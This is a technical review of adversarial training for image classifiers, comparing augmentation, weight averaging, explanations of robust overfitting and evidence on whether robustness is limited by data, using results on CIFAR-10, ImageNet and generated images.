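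Debenedetti's group suggests that heavy augmentation uses up capacity the network needs to resist attacks. But the number of weights does not predict the results well. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S are similar in size, yet only ConvNeXt-T gained at 50 epochs. Heavy augmentation also hurt XCiT-S12 more than XCiT-N12, which has about one ninth as many weights, although the two experiments used different datasets and tests.

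Lack of capacity also does not easily explain XCiT-S12's clean accuracy, which was 71.98% with heavy augmentation and 71.70% without it, while robust accuracy differed by more than nine points. A network that could not fit its training images should have lost clean accuracy too.

Another possible explanation is that heavy augmentation led XCiT-S12 to train against weak perturbations, which would harm robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss from few-step attacks with the loss from 200-step PGD at different points in training, and found that the few-step attacks were more effective on the network trained with the light recipe.

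This problem does not always arise when a developer combines heavy augmentation with a one-step attack. Singh's group trained a pretrained ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem that way for 50 epochs and reached 46.4%. This was only 1.1 points below heavy augmentation with a two-step attack, and well above light augmentation with a two-step attack. They did not report the same test on a transformer.

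Training length may explain why the transformers in Singh's study gained nothing at first. All six networks improved by 2.0 to 5.7 points when training with heavy augmentation continued for 300 epochs. But the study has no 300-epoch runs with light augmentation, so these gains could come from longer training alone. Mo's group found that 80 epochs were no better than 40 for ViT-B and Swin-B with light augmentation. That is weak evidence that heavy augmentation makes longer training worthwhile, although Mo's group used larger networks and much smaller datasets than Singh's study.

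Weight decay also complicates the comparison. Debenedetti's group got its best results by combining light augmentation with a weight decay of 0.5. When Singh's group raised weight decay from their usual 0.05 to 0.5 with heavy augmentation, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S, both with the convolutional stem. These networks seem to tolerate strong weight decay or heavy augmentation, but not both. A fair comparison would tune weight decay separately for light and heavy augmentation.

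### What is known about weight averaging on ImageNet

Singh and colleagues report that weight averaging had "little to no effect" on robustness, but they give no scores. They list the decay rate as 0.9999 in the main text but 0.999 in the appendix. Their smaller networks trained for about 920 steps per epoch, so the influence of old weights would halve in about seven and a half epochs at the higher rate and in less than one at the lower.

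A weak effect would be unsurprising with this recipe, because the learning rate fell smoothly during training, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove. But Liu still gained about one point from averaging on CIFAR-10 with this kind of schedule.

None of these ImageNet studies reports scores for both light and heavy augmentation, each with and without averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix helped on TinyImageNet, but they used averaging in the runs with CutMix and the runs without it, so their result doesn't show whether CutMix helps without averaging. The ImageNet recipes here date from 2021 to 2023, and more recent large-scale training may use different augmentation and averaging. A useful test would be to train a pretrained ConvNeXt-T and a pretrained ViT-S in all four combinations, for both 50 and 300 epochs, with weight decay tuned for each augmentation.

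## What does the sequence show about robust overfitting?

Early experiments tested whether augmentation could prevent robust overfitting. Later results show that preventing it is different from making a network more robust. Some methods stop robust accuracy from falling late in training without raising its peak, while others raise the peak but most of the fall remains.

### The gap, the fall and the best score

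Researchers use "overfitting" to mean either the gap between training and test robust accuracy or the drop in test robust accuracy from its best value to its final one. Neither measures the best value itself, which is roughly what a developer gets by stopping training early.

The gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images can grow without test accuracy falling. If robust accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on the training images and stays at 52% on the test images, the gap grows from 8 to 28 points, but the network is no worse. A small gap also doesn't prove that a network is good, as the strong weight penalties showed.

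The drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last also varies independently of the best score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested both checkpoints with AutoAttack. The last row of the table adds Li and Spratling's result for the weak version of IDBH.

| Network | Training | Best | Final | Fall (points) |
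|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Plain | 47.51% | 42.31% | 5.20 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Plain, stopped early | 47.51% | 47.51% | 0 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Averaging and CutMix | 49.67% | 49.59% | 0.08 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Plain | 51.94% | 45.87% | 6.07 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Averaging | 52.65% | 46.34% | 6.31 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Averaging and CutMix | 55.11% | 53.60% | 1.51 |
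| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Averaging and weak IDBH | 57.70% | 54.10% | 3.60 |

On the PreActResNet-18, weight averaging raised the best score by 2.4 points even though the fall became slightly larger. A method can therefore improve a network without preventing the fall. Adding CutMix then removed almost all of the fall but did not raise the best score, so preventing the fall is not enough to produce a gain.

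In Rebuffi and colleagues' runs, MixUp without weight averaging similarly prevented the fall in robust accuracy but lowered its peak. Rice and colleagues' earlier results did not show this trade-off.

With weight averaging, Li and Spratling's PreActResNet-18 trained with CutMix peaked at 50.57% and then fell by 3.1 points. It reached a higher peak than the CutMix run in the table but also fell further. Li and Spratling trained longer with CutMix, but that may not explain the difference. When Wang and colleagues extended their own CutMix run to 500 epochs, its final score rose only from 49.59% to 49.70%.

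### Learning-rate schedules and network width

Robust accuracy usually peaks just after the first drop in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would avoid the fall. They compared five schedules on a PreActResNet-18:

- the usual two abrupt drops, starting from a rate of 0.1;
- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs;
- a constant rate for 100 epochs, then a steady decline to 0.01 over the next 50;
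- a smooth decline from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve;
- a cyclic schedule, which rises from zero to 0.2 and then returns to zero.

The four smoother schedules all reached a lower peak robust accuracy than the abrupt one, and most still peaked well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule peaked near the end, but stretching it from 200 to 300 epochs lowered both its best and its final robust accuracy.

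A short cyclic schedule worked better with fast one-step adversarial training. After 50 epochs, the network finished with 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the 46.3% peak with the abrupt schedule. However, the network was undertrained with too few epochs and overfitted with too many, so choosing the right schedule length is much like early stopping.

The size of the learning-rate drop affects both the peak in robust accuracy and the decline that follows. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 at epoch 100, the best robust accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 53.3% for the usual drop to 0.01. Wang and colleagues varied the drop from none to a factor of 20 and found that larger drops led to larger declines in robust accuracy. The drop that raises robust accuracy to its peak therefore also starts the decline, at least with this recipe.

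Weight averaging weakens this trade-off. With averaged weights, Wang and colleagues got a higher best score by halving the learning rate than by dividing it by ten, and the score fell only very slightly afterwards. This fits the idea that averaging removes noise from the weights, since removing it would otherwise require a large cut in the learning rate.

Robust overfitting can also begin before the learning rate drops. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues used a starting learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust accuracy declined before the first scheduled drop. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, the decline began after the ninth epoch. They suggest that the learning rate was already low enough for overfitting.

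Larger networks also overfit in this way. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths, up to 20 times the standard width, and at every width the final robust accuracy was below the best reached during training. The best accuracy kept rising with width, while the final accuracy dipped at intermediate widths and improved again beyond five times the standard width. Making a network larger and training it for longer both help it fit the training images, but only the larger size improved test robustness.

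*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* qualifies this result. Its experiments used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and some ran for 1,000 epochs or more. The smallest networks did not overfit, while the robust accuracy of medium-sized ones peaked and then declined. A larger Wide ResNet's robust accuracy began to recover after about 1,000 epochs. Robust overfitting may therefore be a temporary decline, although few developers would train long enough to reach the recovery.

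### Labels that no longer fit the attacked images

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to wrong labels. An attack may make a cat look slightly like a dog, so that the correct label would be 90% cat and 10% dog, but adversarial training keeps the label at 100% cat. If the attack does this to every image, the effect is like mislabelling about 10% of the training set. A network that fits such a set perfectly has memorised the wrong labels.

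The paper proves a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. Under certain smoothness conditions, and with probability $1-\delta$,

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbation, $N$ is the number of training images, and $q$ is the average probability that an original label is correct for its image. $L$ limits how quickly the true label probabilities change between similar images, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of those probabilities near an image. For small perturbations and many images, the bound grows with $\epsilon$ and with the ambiguity of the original photographs. If every photograph is perfectly clear, $q$ is 1 and the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Its conditions would also be hard to check on real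 photographs.

In the most direct test of this explanation, the researchers perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images only once, using an attack on an already robust network, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random noise strong enough to give a similar test error. So overfitting doesn't require an attack that adapts to the network during training, and merely disturbing the pixels isn't enough to cause it.

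The proposed remedy replaces each label $y$ with a blend:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,p_T(x')+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

Here $p_T(x')$ is the prediction of an earlier adversarially trained network on the attacked image. The temperature $T$ controls how confident this prediction is, and $\lambda$ is its share of the new label. The researchers chose both by testing how well the blended predictions fitted attacked validation images. The table gives AutoAttack scores for a PreActResNet-18.

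| Labels | Best | Final | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Blended, standard settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| Blended, tuned settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

The tuned labels nearly removed the fall and raised the best score by 1.7 points. With TRADES, they reduced the fall from 2.97 points to 0.36 but raised the best score by only 0.25, which again shows that the fall and the best score can change separately. These results are good evidence that labels matter, but they don't prove that the original labels were wrong, because the earlier network's predictions also convey which classes resemble each other.

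A 2022 paper by Yinpeng Dong and others makes a related argument about memorising hard labels, which give one class a probability of 1. Their remedy is temporal ensembling, which uses the network's own earlier predictions as softer targets. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the fall in robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18 from 5.2 points to 1.0 and raised the best score to 50.12%. On the Wide ResNet, robust accuracy still fell by 2.3 points.

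Another 2022 paper, by Chaojian Yu and others, links robust overfitting to attacked training images that already have a small loss. Wang and colleagues list a best score of 50.70% and a final score of 50.32% for a version of Yu's method on the PreActResNet-18. However, they classify both this version and AWP as methods that flatten the loss around the weights. AWP reached 50.09% and 49.85% in the same comparison, so flatness could explain most of the improvement.

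### An imbalance between attack and network

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a contest between the attack and the weight updates. Lowering the learning rate lets the network fit the fine patterns that the attack adds to each image, which it cannot do at a high rate. The attack is then too weak to counter the weight updates.

Suppose the attack adds a faint pattern typical of dogs to a training image of a cat. Once the learning rate has dropped, the network memorises the image as a cat and wrongly learns to associate the pattern with cats. An attacker who wants a test image of a dog classified as a cat can then use patterns typical of dogs, which are easier to add to a picture of a dog than patterns from another class.

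To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 at a constant learning rate, and its robust accuracy did not fall. Whenever they lowered the learning rate, robust accuracy fell afterwards. They also collected attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. These checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly when the learning rate stayed constant, but most of them correctly after it was lowered.

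This is strong evidence that the learning rate drop triggers robust overfitting in the usual recipe. It does not show that a drop is always necessary, given the results on SVHN and the overfitting at a constant learning rate in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. That paper's experiments used no weight decay, which may explain part of the difference.

If the false-association explanation is right, and attacked training cats often pass for dogs before the drop, attacked test dogs should pass for cats more often after it. Wang and colleagues found this relationship across pairs of classes, and it was almost absent without a drop. But wrong labels could produce it too. An attacked cat that looks partly like a dog but is labelled "cat" is, in effect, a partly mislabelled dog. Memorising it would make the network more likely to call dogs cats, so the two explanations may describe the same process.

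Stronger attacks help distinguish these explanations better. If larger perturbations make more labels wrong, they should make overfitting worse. Wang and colleagues found that the fall in robust accuracy grew as they raised the perturbation bound to about 10/255, but shrank as they raised it further to 20/255. Raising the bound from 8/255 to 12/255 only after the learning rate dropped also reduced the fall. Combined with weight averaging, this change raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD above 57%, compared with 55.05% for weight averaging alone in their main comparison. A bound of 16/255 lowered robust accuracy.

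These results favour the imbalance explanation over a simple version of the label explanation. They do not contradict the theorem about wrong labels, because it gives only a lower bound on the amount of noise.

Wang's group then designed ReBAT to restore the balance. It uses a smaller drop in the learning rate and penalises differences between the current and averaged networks' predictions on attacked images. Its best scores were 51.13% on the PreActResNet-18 and 54.78% on the Wide ResNet, and neither network got worse by the end of training. However, the averaged network's predictions also act as soft labels, so ReBAT's success fits both explanations.

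### Loss of features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that an overfitting network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks. Early in training, they help the network rule out the other eight classes. Later, when the loss is already low, they become a disadvantage because they raise the "truck" score on an image labeled "100% automobile". The network then relies more on features that only one class has, and loses useful evidence.

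Wei and colleagues measured this with the last layer of the network, which multiplies each internal feature by a separate weight for each class. They averaged these products over the attacked test images of each class, calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, and added up the positive similarities. A higher total means the network uses more shared features.

| Training bound | Total at epoch 10 | Total at best | Total at end | Robust, best | Robust, final |
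|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The total fell along with robust accuracy in all three cases. It fell less with larger bounds, and Wei and colleagues suggest that these networks learned fewer shared features and so had fewer to lose. The total hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints with a bound of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, or when the network learned from another network's soft predictions.

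Shared features cannot fully explain robustness. At epoch 10, the network trained with a bound of 8/255 had a much higher total than at the end of training, but its robust accuracy was only 36.9%. The measurements also don't establish the direction of cause, because a network that memorises individual images may lose shared features as a side effect.

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a simplified mathematical model. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. Every feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the classes that have it, and is zero elsewhere. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to each shared one. With an attack of size $\epsilon<\mu/2$ and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the training loss is lowest at

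$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Shared features therefore get less weight than a class's own feature, and they get none once $\epsilon$ reaches $\tfrac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$, which is about 0.36 when $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Yet raising $w_2$ to equal $w_1$ would make the correct class more likely to outscore any one other class under attack, so minimising the loss can reduce robustness. Softer labels increase the weight on shared features in this model.

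But the model does not describe overfitting in the usual sense. Its loss is an average over all possible examples, so training and test accuracy cannot differ. Taken literally, it predicts that the network would drop shared features even with unlimited data, yet training on 500,000 extra images largely prevents the fall in robust accuracy. The model also gives only the weights at the end of training, so it doesn't explain why robust accuracy rises before it falls.

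### Predictions about augmentation and averaging

Li and Spratling found that harder augmentations made robust overfitting milder. But if wrong labels cause robust overfitting, some augmentations should make it worse. A large Cutout square can hide most of a cat while the label remains "100% cat", and the attack then makes the image even more ambiguous. The finding fits the label explanation only if varied images are also harder to memorise and this benefit outweighs the extra label noise.

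Soft labels should help under both the label and shared-feature explanations. CutMix and MixUp use soft labels, though these reflect how the images were combined, not what the attack did. In Rebuffi and colleagues' runs without weight averaging, Cutout overfitted but CutMix and MixUp did not, which fits the prediction. But in Li and Spratling's runs, the smallest fall came from combining AutoAugment and Cutout, which keep hard labels, so variety seems to have mattered more than soft labels there.

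The imbalance explanation predicts that augmentation reduces the fall by making the attack's patterns harder to memorise. If this were CutMix's only benefit, it should add nothing to ReBAT, which already prevents the fall. On the Wide ResNet, CutMix raised the best score by 2.5 points with averaging and by 1.0 point with ReBAT. Preventing the fall may therefore explain part of CutMix's benefit, but probably not all of it. On the PreActResNet-18, adding CutMix to ReBAT lowered the best score by about one point after 200 epochs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to underfitting. Training for 500 epochs raised the final score from 50.22% to 51.32%, about the same as ReBAT without CutMix.

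All these explanations lead to much the same prediction about averaging. The versions of a network from late in training have probably memorised many of the same errors, or lost the same shared features, so averaging them cannot undo that. The six-point falls with averaging alone are consistent with this.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* uses an exponential average with a decay rate of 0.999 and a second, ordinarily trained teacher. The averaged network still lost about one point by the end of training with standard settings for the blended labels, but about 0.1 points with tuned settings. The best scores under the two settings differed by only about 0.3 points, so better labels mainly made the averaged network less dependent on early stopping.

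Wei and colleagues did not test augmentation or weight averaging, but their measure could show whether CutMix preserves shared features better than Cutout does. The class-pair test from Wang and colleagues could show whether either augmentation prevents false associations. Applying both methods to networks whose scores fall by similar amounts from different peaks would also help separate the causes of the fall from the causes of a higher peak.

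## Does it show that robustness is limited by data?

Extra training images make adversarially trained networks more robust, and good ones help more than augmentation does. But having only the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 was not what limited the early networks. With weight averaging, CutMix provides about a third of the gain that comes from adding 500,000 photographs, and images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can provide all of it.

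"Limited by data" can refer to a theorem about simplified data, the observation that adding images helps, or the much stronger claim that a shortage of images is the main obstacle to robustness. The first two can both be true even if the third is false.

### A model in which robustness needs more examples

The theorem comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They started with a Wide ResNet that fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so the failure was mainly in robustness.

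They then studied a much simpler problem with two classes. Each example $x$ consists of $d$ numbers and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here $\theta$ and $-\theta$ are the centres of the positive and negative classes, and $z$ is random Gaussian noise. The coordinates of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, while $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, so for large $d$ the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal. A classifier that adds up the evidence from all the coordinates can still be right 99% of the time after seeing a single labelled example.

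Now suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples $n$ needed for a robust classifier satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants and $\epsilon$ is neither tiny nor larger than 1/4. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning algorithm does noticeably better under attack than always giving the same answer. At the upper limit, a simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error. For a fixed $\epsilon$, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, apart from the logarithm.

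The lower limit arises because a learner knows little about $\theta$ after a few examples. Its best estimates of the coordinates of $\theta$ are typically about $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ in size, and the largest of the $d$ estimates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times bigger. If even the largest is below $\epsilon$, the attacker can cancel the whole estimate, so that the two classes look the same to the learner. The attacker can do this when $n$ is below roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, this threshold has the same form as the lower limit.

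A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Doubling an image's width and height would double the requirement. But we can't use the theorem to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 needs, because real photographs don't follow the two Gaussian distributions it assumes.

Schmidt and colleagues' other model shows how much the type of data matters. Each coordinate in this model is $+1$ or $-1$, and noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is then enough for robustness. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference.

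Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took more images than reaching it on clean images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. But their results depend on the training methods of 2018 as well as on the data, and a better method could reach the same robust accuracy with fewer images.

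The theorem's lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including those that augment examples, average weights or train an image generator first. If the networks of 2020 had already reached such a limit for CIFAR-10, CutMix could not have improved them. CutMix does use some knowledge from outside the training set, namely that part of a cat is still evidence of a cat. The rounding step likewise works because someone knew what the data looked like.

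### Extra photographs compared with CutMix

Rice and colleagues found that 500,000 extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy, unlike Cutout and MixUp. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues varied the number of extra images. They ranked photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images by how confidently an ordinary classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, and kept the top 200,000, 500,000 or one million. With these sets, a Wide ResNet-28-10 reached robust accuracies of 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89% respectively, compared with 50.80% without extra images.

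The slight drop at one million is no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the second half-million images clearly added nothing. Gowal and colleagues suggest that images further down the ranking are less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The choice of images also matters when their number stays the same. The network scored 58.41%, 0.7 points lower, with the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected using a different classifier.

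Rebuffi and colleagues tested both augmentation and extra photographs, using averaged weights throughout. On the Wide ResNet-28-10, they got 54.44% robust accuracy with pad-and-crop, 57.50% with CutMix, and 63.05% with pad-and-crop and Carmon's extra images. CutMix gained 3.06 points over pad-and-crop, or 36% of the 8.61 points that the extra images added.

The table extends this calculation to other cases. In the last two rows, the scores with pad-and-crop and with extra images come from Gowal and colleagues' 2020 study, which used an earlier recipe.

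| Dataset and bound | Network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | Extra images | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 63.05% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 65.88% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 74.50% | 76.66% | 80.53% | 36% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 30.03% | 32.43% | 36.88% | 35% |

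In the second row, using the 57.14% that Gowal and colleagues had measured as the baseline would raise the share to 34%. The agreement between the rows is striking, but the share is only a rough measure because the runs with and without extra images differed in several other ways:

- **Batch size.** Both kinds of run made about 39,000 weight updates. With extra images, each batch had 1,024 images instead of 512, so the network processed twice as many in total.
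- **Learning rate.** It fell smoothly to zero with extra images, but dropped once by a factor of ten without them.
- **Weight averaging.** The decay rate was 0.995 with extra images and 0.999 without them, which gives half-lives of about 138 and 693 updates.
- **Labels.** An ordinary classifier labelled the extra images, so some of their labels are wrong.

If the larger batches or the smoother schedule helped, part of the 8.61 points came from them and not from the photographs, and CutMix's true share is higher. But the decay rate of 0.999 is too high for pad-and-crop, and if a better rate added half a point to the baseline, CutMix's share would fall to 32%.

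Augmentation can also do better than CutMix alone. Combined with the reduced version of RandAugment, CutMix reached 58.09% on the smaller network, a gain 42% as large as the one from extra images. But extra data can also help more than these half a million images did, and the better selection by Gowal and colleagues might have widened the gap.

Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison of similar images suggests that extra photographs help more than CutMix because they give the network new objects to learn from, while CutMix mostly rearranges objects already in the training set. The closest match to an extra photograph was a CIFAR-10 training image in 30.1% of cases and a test image in 29.2%, whereas CutMix images mostly resembled training images.

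### Images generated from the training set

A generator can add new images without new photographs. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generators only on CIFAR-10's training images. Their main experiments used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps.

According to the preprint, the group drew five million images from the generator, labelled them with an ordinary classifier also trained only on CIFAR-10, and kept the 100,000 most confidently labelled images in each class. They then trained the robust network on a mixture of these images and the original photographs.

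Gowal and colleagues compared several generators, each supplying one million images to a Wide ResNet-28-10. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. The simplest generator fits a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values in each class and produces coloured blurs. The middle columns of the table show how often a generated image's closest match was a training image or a test image, rather than another generated image.

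| Source of extra images | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 29.3% | 29.2% | 60.73% |

Even the blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. Images from the diffusion model raised it by 6.29 points, which is twice the gain from CutMix and 73% of the gain from 500,000 photographs.

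Having many images is not enough by itself. A network trained only on the diffusion model's images reached 58.43% robust accuracy, four points better than one trained on the photographs. A network trained only on BigGAN's images reached just 43.34%. It did over 50 points better on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10's test photographs, so it had learned to be robust on the wrong kind of image.

Label accuracy matters less than one might expect. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their 95.68% accurate labelling classifier with one that was only 74.47% accurate, the Wide ResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, more than with CutMix.

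They then trained on 100 million generated images for 2,000 epochs, where an epoch means 50,000 images, original or generated. The network therefore trained on a typical generated image at most once and had little chance to memorise it. Robust accuracy rose to 63.38% on the Wide ResNet-28-10 and 66.10% on the Wide ResNet-70-16, slightly above the 63.05% and 65.88% reached with 500,000 extra photographs. A ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, higher than the 57.14% of the largest network trained on the original photographs alone.

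The improvement from generated images is the best evidence against the idea that CIFAR-10 is simply too small. The generator was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, so it could add no information about cats or ships beyond what was in those photographs and the assumptions built into its design. The improvement must come from using the same photographs better.

New photographs are still useful. Matching the results from extra photographs took 200 generated images per photograph, and 2.5 times as many epochs as Rebuffi and colleagues list for their runs with photographs. Using a hundred times as many generated images, with longer training, added only about 2.6 points on each of the two Wide ResNets.

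Generated images helped on other datasets too. On SVHN they raised robust accuracy by 4.07 points, compared with only 0.49 for CutMix. On TinyImageNet they raised it by 5.10 points, but the generator was trained on the full ImageNet, which includes outside data. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, a ResNet-152 gained just 0.86 points. The smaller gain could be because data is less scarce on ImageNet, but larger images are also harder to generate well.

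### CutMix on top of added images

On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, the gains from CutMix and extra images mostly do not add together, which suggests that the two partly solve the same problem. The table shows robust accuracy from the preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues.

| Added images | Network | Pad-and-crop | CutMix | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
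| None | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
| 1 million generated | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0 |
| 1 million generated | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 |
| 500,000 photographs | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
| 500,000 photographs | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the loss on the smaller network to its limited capacity. Real photographs are more useful than augmented ones, and the smaller network cannot take full advantage of both, so training with CutMix takes up capacity that would be better used for the real photographs. The larger network can benefit from the additional variety.

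The difference between the two networks appears with both photographs and generated images, which supports this explanation. But each change is less than one point, and the smaller network's scores vary by a few tenths of a point between runs. CutMix also raised clean accuracy in all four cases with added images, including a rise from 89.42% to 89.90% where robust accuracy fell. One might expect an overloaded network to lose clean accuracy too, as the ResNet-18 did when trained with CutMix on CIFAR-10 alone.

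The 500,000 added photographs prevent robust overfitting by themselves, which leaves CutMix less to improve. This may partly explain why its gain shrinks on both networks, but not why it makes the smaller one worse. The shorter weight average may also have contributed, since CutMix works best with a long one.

On CIFAR-100, CutMix raised the smaller network's robust accuracy with generated images from 31.23% to 32.85%, almost the same gain as without them. Limited capacity also does not explain this result well, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which should make it harder for the smaller network to fit generated images and CutMix together. Both methods may have helped because CIFAR-100 has only 500 photographs per class, which leaves more room for improvement.

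Heavy augmentation may help less on CIFAR-10 as image generators improve, since *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* found no benefit from it when training with a million images from a stronger diffusion model.

### Is a shortage of images the main obstacle?

The argument that data limits robustness is that new images have produced the largest gains. No augmentation of the original photographs has improved robustness nearly as much as adding 500,000 extra ones, which helps both large and small networks. A developer who has a fixed training method and can collect additional relevant photographs should expect them to help more than CutMix.

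The evidence against a data limit is that better methods have produced much more robust networks from the same 50,000 photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues measured 42.27% robust accuracy on a Wide ResNet-28-10 without augmentation or weight averaging. The same network design has since reached 63.38% with 100 million images generated from those photographs, a gain of 21 points.

Both sets of results make sense if adversarial training is limited more by a lack of varied examples than by a lack of information. New photographs supply variety most efficiently. A good generator can supply as much, but it needs many more images and more computation. CutMix adds almost no computation but supplies less variety. On this view, augmentation failed at first because the training methods of the time could not use additional variety well, so those failures do not show that the existing photographs could not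 improve robustness further.

Repeating Schmidt and colleagues' subset experiment with current methods would test this more directly. Researchers could train one generator on 10,000 photographs, another on 25,000 and a third on all 50,000, then train robust networks on the same number of generated images from each. If robust accuracy were still rising steeply at 50,000 photographs, a lack of photographs would be limiting even the best methods. If it had levelled off, the remaining errors would have to come from something else.

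Network size may also limit robustness. The Wide ResNet-70-16 beat the smaller Wide ResNet-28-10 by 2.7 points on the original photographs, 2.9 with a million generated images, 2.7 with 100 million, and 2.8 with extra photographs. If the original photographs had been the only limit, the larger network should have gained little until more images were added. Its advantage was instead about the same with or without them, which also means that the added images helped both networks about equally. Neither data nor network size was therefore the only limit over this range. The network that led RobustBench in April 2026 had more weights and used more images.
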